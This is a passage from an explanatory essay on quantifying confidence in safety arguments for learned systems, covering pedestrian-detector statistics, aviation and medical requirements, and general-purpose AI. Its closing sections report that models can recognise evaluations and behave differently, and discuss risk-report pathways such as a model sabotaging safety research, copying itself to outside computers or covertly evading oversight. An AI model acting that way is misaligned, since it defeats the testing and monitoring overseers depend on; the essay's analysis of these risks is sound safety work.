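The notation makes opinions easy to combine, for instance by merging two independent sets of tests or weighting several opinions by how often each situation occurs. But the uncertainty in an opinion depends only on the number of observations. With 22 observations it is 0.08, even if the fog was unusual or the test images were a poor match for the road.

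### One error rate or one for each situation

The 5 and 17 come from a test of this approach on real images. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate opinion on the detector for each. They trained YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They then sorted 10,000 validation images by weather and light and counted how many of the people in them the detector found.

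| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled rate of 65.3% looks very certain but gives no information about fog. An engineer who sees only this rate has no reason to restrict the function on foggy mornings. The separate opinions show that the rate for those mornings is low and based on little data. Herd and colleagues would either restrict the function in these conditions or first collect more data on them.

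The fog result is somewhat uncertain because the 22 people may come from a handful of images, and the detector could have missed several of them for the same reason. If they were independent cases, they would be enough to show that the detector is worse in fog, since 65% is far outside the range of 10% to 44%. Detection rates are low overall because every labelled person counts equally, though Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing a distant, mostly hidden person matters less than missing one who is close and in full view.

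Herd and colleagues also combined the opinions for all situations into one overall opinion. It had the same expected rate, 65.3%, but 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. That much uncertainty corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650, and it widens the 95% range from about ±0.6 to ±2.8 percentage points. The researchers therefore call the pooled figure potentially overconfident.

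That criticism goes too far for the overall rate. If the images are a random sample of the traffic the car will meet, fog appears in them at its natural frequency, and the narrow range around the pooled rate is correct. Part of the larger uncertainty comes from how subjective logic combines opinions. The pooled rate is misleading when applied to a particular situation, or when the mix of situations changes.

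The approach also depends on the car identifying which situation it is in. When this is uncertain, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations. If the car estimates an 80% probability that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. Herd and colleagues tested what happens if the software assigns easy cases to the wrong situation, and found that the opinions gradually become more alike. They consider the results robust to realistic errors of this kind.

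The counts suggest that estimates for situations with little data are more fragile. If the software wrongly labelled just 1% of the people seen in clear daylight as people in fog at dawn, the fog group would gain about 28 hits and 15 misses. The expected detection rate in fog would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.08 to 0.03. A small rate of labelling errors in a common situation can therefore outweigh the evidence for a rare one and make the wrong figure look better supported.

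The validation images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Assuming a base rate of 50%, the method gives an expected detection rate of 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. This is more sensible than concluding that the detector never detects trucks in such fog, but with so little data, the 33% comes mostly from the assumed base rate. With dozens of conditions instead of two, most situations would have similarly few images, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the amount of data.

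Herd and colleagues state that the overall opinion assumes the listed situations are exhaustive, so it does not account for any that nobody has thought of. This is the most important limit for unknown hazards. For example, ice on a truck on a sunny winter day would count as "clear, daytime", with an uncertainty of only 0.0005.

### From a detection rate to confidence in a claim

Developers can also attach opinions to the claims in a safety case and update them as the car drives. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a traffic cone detector used at roadworks. In tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. After adding some uncertainty for doubts about the data, they use this as the starting opinion on a claim about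 the detector's performance. In simulated drives, a safety performance indicator checks in each frame whether the detector has missed too large a share of the nearby cones.

Ordinary Bayesian updating would react very slowly. One more miss after 2,440 cones lowers the expected rate by only 0.04 percentage points. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually while the indicator stays within its limit and cuts it immediately after a violation. They acknowledge that the result no longer follows from Bayesian statistics, so it can serve as a warning but not as the probability that the claim is true.

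The starting value has a similar problem, because a detection rate of 95.7% is not the same as 95.7% confidence that the detector is good enough. Finding 2,334 of 2,440 cones makes it practically certain that, at least on such data, the detector meets a requirement to find 90% of cones and fails a requirement to find 99%. The confidence can't be calculated from the counts alone, because it also depends on the requirement. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds a related gap in other work, which suggests that subjective logic could help to set target values for a model but doesn't explain how.

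### The dispute over numerical confidence

Other methods assign a number to every claim in a safety case and calculate confidence in the top claim from those below it. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such proposals at NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used subjective logic or related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each published example, then changed it to see whether the method would give an implausible result. Nine of the twelve did. Only two proposals included any empirical assessment, and most relied on one example that gave a plausible answer.

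Averaging confidence across claims can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in each of nine claims about a monitor, but only 10% confident that the car recognises when it leaves its domain. The average is 90%, even though the monitor probably doesn't work where the car needs it most. Multiplying the ten figures gives 9%, which is a much better measure of confidence in an argument that needs all ten claims to be true.

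Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to release a critical system. They also warned that decision-makers may trust a poor argument because it looks mathematical. They acknowledged that one counterexample doesn't prove that a method is bad on average, but they put the burden of proof on the method's supporters and asked for controlled experiments or historical studies.

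The most detailed reply is *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). In this approach, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and look for facts that would defeat it. They assign probabilities only after these checks, to express their own degree of belief. They therefore don't need the probabilities to detect a broken argument, because they should already have rejected it.

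Bloomfield and Rushby also changed how they calculate confidence. They used to multiply the confidence in all the supporting claims, or add up the doubts. For the five claims about the monitor, at 95% each, multiplying gives 77% if the claims are independent. Adding the five doubts of 5% gives a confidence of at least 75% whether or not the claims are independent. Neither method works for a full safety case, because with 131 pieces of evidence at 99% each, the product is 27% and the doubts add up to more than 100%.

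They no longer recommend these calculations for general use, because the result for the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument is built. In their new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several supports. For instance, two different kinds of test for the same flaw can raise confidence, while claims about separate circumstances need another formula. They show that the method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, which answers the specific objections but is weaker evidence than the experiments and historical studies the critics asked for.

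They also argue that words, like numbers, can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on precise risk figures that didn't capture engineers' serious concerns. These examples support using both words and numbers, but they give no reason to let a high number override a specific concern.

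There is little experience with getting estimates from experts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tried out Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, reports that only one respondent had a positive view of quantitative methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates.

Numerical methods also take time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three of them would need 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 parts. Most of that time comes from assuming that each judgment about a piece of evidence takes five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to check whether somebody signed a document, but judging whether a calibration test is valid in fog would take far longer. These estimates are therefore probably much too low for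 a learned component.

The calculation can still be useful for comparing options, even if nobody trusts the final figure. Suppose an assessor assigns 95% to four of the monitor's five claims and 50% to the fifth, that it recognizes unfamiliar conditions. The product is 41%. Raising the four strong claims to 99% would increase it only to 48%, while raising the weak one to 95% would increase it to 77%. The assessor can conclude that further work on calibration in familiar weather would add little, and the conclusion would be the same if the weak claim were given 40% or 60%.

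## Whether the approach carries over to aircraft, medicine and general-purpose AI

The vehicle argument has gaps, but it also has advantages that are easy to overlook because every carmaker has them. Traffic next month will mostly resemble traffic this month, a collision is easy to recognise, and a car can slow down when its software is unsure. Anyone who wants to use the same methods elsewhere has to check for six conditions:

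| Condition | What it provides for vehicles |
|---|---|
| Bounded domain | The maker can state where the system works, and test there |
| Measurable exposure | Test kilometres can stand in for customers' kilometres |
| Countable harm | Events per kilometre give a rate to limit |
| Human benchmark | Crash statistics show how much risk people already live with |
| Safe fallback | The car can slow down or stop |
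| Feedback from the field | Crashes and violations reveal what testing missed |

Even cars meet these conditions imperfectly. The feedback about Austin's school buses, for example, came from the school district's cameras.

### Aircraft

Aircraft meet most of the conditions at least as well as cars. Operators count flight hours, investigators examine accidents in detail, and certification guidance already sets a maximum probability for each class of failure. The fallback is the difficult condition, because an aircraft can't stop in flight and needs a pilot or a second system that can take over.

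Aviation's probability limits have not applied to software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* explains that engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, but for software they follow a development process that gets stricter as the possible consequences of failure get worse. This process is meant to find and correct mistakes in the logic that programmers write. A learned component will make some errors however carefully engineers develop it, so it needs a failure rate, as hardware does.

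The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or share a task with one, but not more autonomous systems. Makers have to define the operational design domain and collect data that represent it. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain and how confident its outputs are, and report both to its users. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications, and EASA planned to apply them to particular areas of aviation in a later proposal.

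The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and approving such systems, and regulators sit on the committees. According to the same paper, the standard was still unpublished in 2025. Parts of the paper had already informed the committees' work. The paper also finds that EASA's 2024 guidance doesn't explain how to turn an aircraft's safety target into a requirement on a model.

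### From flight hours to images

The paper works out such a requirement for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The pilots are already looking for these signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which may happen at most once per 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the components with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the failures that can lead to the missing warning. The share for undetected signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000.

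The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the camera has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. In the three seconds a pilot needs to react, the aircraft covers 46 metres, and hard braking takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it overlooks a sign that the network misses in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in a share p of images, and the images are independent, the probability of overlooking it is

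P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the limit when p is 12.4%. The paper sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, which gives P ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would then overlook only one sign in 20,000.

But the images aren't independent, because they show the same sign a tenth of a second apart. Suppose 1% of signs stand in front of a low sun and the network misses them in half of the images, while its average miss rate per image over all signs remains 10%. The software would then miss 39% of the signs in low sun. That alone is 39 missed signs in 10,000, about 20 times the limit, although the network still meets its requirement.

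The paper acknowledges the dependence but argues that the formula is good enough for setting requirements. The maker must then test the system on real image sequences. This includes testing it against the limit for whole signs, which takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign under the zero-event rule. The paper calculates that measuring the network's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% probability takes about 26,400 independent images.

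These tests are feasible only because the pilots are the main protection. If overlooking a sign could destroy the aircraft, the limit would be 10⁻⁹ per flight hour instead of 10⁻³. If that limit were divided in the same way, the test would take 15 billion approaches.

This calculation counts only hits and misses and does not use the network's own uncertainty. That uncertainty could help at the edge of the domain, because the paper requires the system to ensure that the network receives only the kind of images it was designed for. This means that something has to recognise the other images, and doing so is also the hardest part of the case for a car's monitor. The paper leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes its requirements too optimistic.

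### Medicine

A medical device's intended use limits its domain, for example to finding breast cancer in the mammograms of women invited to screening. Hospitals count their patients, and doctors who read the same images provide a benchmark. Screening also has a better fallback than driving, because a doubtful mammogram can wait for a radiologist. Feedback is the weak condition, because a cancer that everyone missed may take years to appear.

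In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The agencies ask makers to monitor devices after release and to tell users how the model performs in relevant subgroups, which inputs it accepts and what its known limitations are. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asks makers to report test results with confidence intervals. Such an interval describes average performance over many patients, so a doctor can't use it to judge how uncertain the model's output is for a particular mammogram. The device would need to give an uncertainty estimate for each case.

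Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* by simulating it on past examinations from the German screening programme. Their software decided cases where it had high confidence and referred the rest to a radiologist. The external test set contained 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 without, from two sites that had not supplied the internal test data.

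On its own, the software found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, which was worse than the average radiologist. Together, the software and a radiologist found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone, and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, these gains would mean one or two more cancers found and about 100 fewer false alarms per 10,000 women. The software correctly identified 63% of the examinations as normal without any help.

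The improvement depends on the uncertainty estimate, which separated the cases the software handles well from those it handles badly. This is the best evidence so far that such an estimate can make a decision safer, but it comes from a simulation, and radiologists might work differently if they received only the difficult cases. The screening programme had also detected every cancer in the test, so the result provides little evidence about cancers that neither the radiologists nor the software would find.

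To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 cleared examinations missed a cancer, a hospital would need about 30,000 cleared examinations with no missed cancers, and it would have to follow the women until their next screening to find any. The uncertainty estimate may also become unreliable at another hospital, as conformal prediction did on tissue images from a new source. The share of cancers found was consistent across the study's eight sites and three makes of scanner, but a fourth make would need a new test.

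### Requests have no traffic pattern

General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, has no intended use that limits what people may ask of it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose engineers start from a precise specification. Developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour can also change with the wording of a request, further training, or the tools around it.

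A carmaker can sample traffic because most traffic doesn't depend on how its cars behave, but what people ask a model does depend on how the model behaves. If it becomes good at legal questions, people ask it more legal questions. Suppose it gives wrong answers to 1% of everyday questions and 20% of legal ones. If the share of legal questions rises from 2% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.9%, although the model hasn't changed.

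Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with because people can make a rare failure common, whereas metal overpasses don't become more common because a car brakes for them. A certain wording might make a model give dangerous instructions, yet occur by chance only once in a billion requests. A test on a million random requests would almost certainly miss it, and an estimate of the missing mass would correctly treat it as negligible. But once somebody posts the wording online, thousands of people could use it the same day.

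Lee and colleagues point out that many companies also build products on someone else's model, which the owner can update without notice. The company then can't keep the version it tested.

An AI application with a narrower purpose meets some of the conditions that general-purpose AI does not. Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system for evaluating tenders. An agency can count tenders, compare the system's scores with those of its officials, and let the officials overrule it. But the officials' judgments are not a reliable standard of truth either. If the officials and the model share a bias against small firms, the comparison won't reveal it. Lee and colleagues note that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever formally certified those people or that software.

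### Errors in open-ended answers

Measuring calibration requires a rule for deciding which answers are right. This is simple for detecting pedestrians, since a pedestrian is either in front of the car or not. It is harder for a contract summary, which can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an important clause, and two lawyers may disagree about whether the missing clause is important. For a long answer, the developer also has to decide whether one wrong date makes the whole answer wrong.

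Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask a model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all mean Paris but are worded differently, they form one group and the entropy is zero. If five mean Paris and five mean Lyon, the entropy is 1 bit, and some of the answers must be wrong. The method doesn't require the right answer. But it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, just as an ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members learned.

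Model uncertainty is easier to study with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on such a test with how often those answers were correct. The calibration error was 0.7% after the initial training and 7.4% after the further training that turned the model into an assistant. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong, Hu and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Most of the figures were between 80% and 100%, and they were generally too high.

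Those models are old by now, but the problem has persisted, as the 2026 results of Michael and colleagues showed. An invented example illustrates how overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out:

| Questions | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 95% |
| Hard | 75% | 65% |
| Half easy, half hard | 80% | 80% |
| One fifth easy, four fifths hard | 77% | 71% |

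A general-purpose model can look perfectly calibrated on an even mix of easy and hard questions, yet give overconfident answers to customers who ask mostly hard ones. A developer could correct the model's confidence figures separately for each kind of question, much as engineers calibrate a detector separately for fog and for night. But the developer would have to sort questions into kinds beforehand, and new kinds keep appearing.

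Even imperfect confidence estimates can be useful if the system has an easy fallback. A chatbot can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. An agent halfway through moving a company's database has no easy fallback, because stopping may leave the data in a worse state than finishing would.

### When the system can recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and fully control their emissions only during the test. Every laboratory result was correct, but the cars never ran that way for customers. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

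A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish evaluations from real use, even when it didn't mention this. If a model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test is no longer a representative sample of its behaviour.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one of every 1,000 real tasks, never does so in a task it recognises as a test, and recognises 80% of tests. By the zero-event rule, 3,000 representative tests would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem if the model recognised none of them. Because it recognises 80%, only 600 can reveal the problem, and the chance falls to 45%. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. At 80%, running five times as many tests would restore the 95% chance, but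 only if the unrecognised tests resemble real use. Those tests may well offer few opportunities to cause harm, because scenarios with an obvious opportunity are probably the easiest to recognise.

The model's stated confidence can't solve this problem because its calibration must also be tested. If a model's behavior in tests conceals what it would do in real use, its reported confidence may be misleading too. Evidence from real use avoids this problem if the developer can see what the model did, but it is available only after the model is deployed.

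### Safety cases graded in words

Developers of advanced models now publish arguments that resemble safety cases, but they mostly express confidence in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It rates severe, unknown misalignment across a wide range of uses as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, it rates catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

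Readers can interpret words like these very differently. A reader who takes "somewhat likely" to mean 55% expects safeguards to fail 45% of the time, more than twice as often as a reader who takes it to mean 80%.

The report describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself to outside computers, and separately claims that this list is sufficient. Any missing pathways correspond to the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448. A carmaker can at least check its list of scenarios against what its test cars encounter, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how many pathways are missing.

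Much of the argument also rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight deliberately. If the claim is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there has been none, but if not, several safeguards can fail together. For example, three independent safeguards that each let through 10% of harmful actions would together let through one in 1,000. Adding a 10% chance that the model can evade all three at once raises that to about one in ten. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

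Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

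A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) described an earlier report in which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by two models as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had extended that assessment to future models within a stated scope. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

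The October review was also less independent than an outside assessment of a car would ideally be. Jurkovic and colleagues, who relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and concluded that it did not adequately support the claim that the risk of AI automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more access to internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is therefore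 not enough if the developer and a well-informed reviewer can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

### What is worth borrowing

The case for borrowing from vehicle standards is strongest for practices that don't depend on a stable distribution of requests. One is monitoring tied to specific claims, with checks on the monitor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months and lowered its assessment of the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a result. Regularly testing the classifier on known examples of misuse could have revealed such a gap much sooner.

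Explicit limits also help, even when people disagree about whether a model has crossed them. METR's objection in November concerned a stated threshold, so Anthropic can answer it with better measurements. It is harder to know what evidence would settle an argument about whether a risk is "low" or "very low".

Staged release carries over as well, and matters more because software spreads faster than cars. Suppose a fault causes one harmful event in 10 million conversations. A trial with 10,000 users who each have ten conversations a day would take 100 days, on average, to produce the first event. With 100 million users, there would be about 100 events on the first day. As with cars, the trial has to last long enough to rule out this rate, which takes about 300 days without an event for 95% confidence. That is a long time in a field where new models appear every few weeks. The trial also helps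 only if people can recover from the first event.

The argument against the analogy is that it makes the field seem more mature than it is. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, sees no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that models were trained to do well on those benchmarks. Companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the coming months, because AI that speeds up its own development could suddenly become much more capable.

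This objection is strongest against borrowing the numbers. A bound on catastrophic harm calculated from the zero-event rule would look like a vehicle safety claim but lack the representative sampling that makes such a claim meaningful. The objection is weaker against borrowing the practices, since ISO 21448 also calls for carmakers to monitor their cars for hazards they couldn't measure beforehand. But a formal safety case could do harm if regulators accepted its structure as a substitute for evidence.

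Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about how a model might go wrong, looking for evidence, and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then repeat the work on their own models, and outsiders could judge whether it was done well. Road safety offers a precedent for this too, since the insurers' institute could independently compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because the cars' crash and mileage data were available outside the company.
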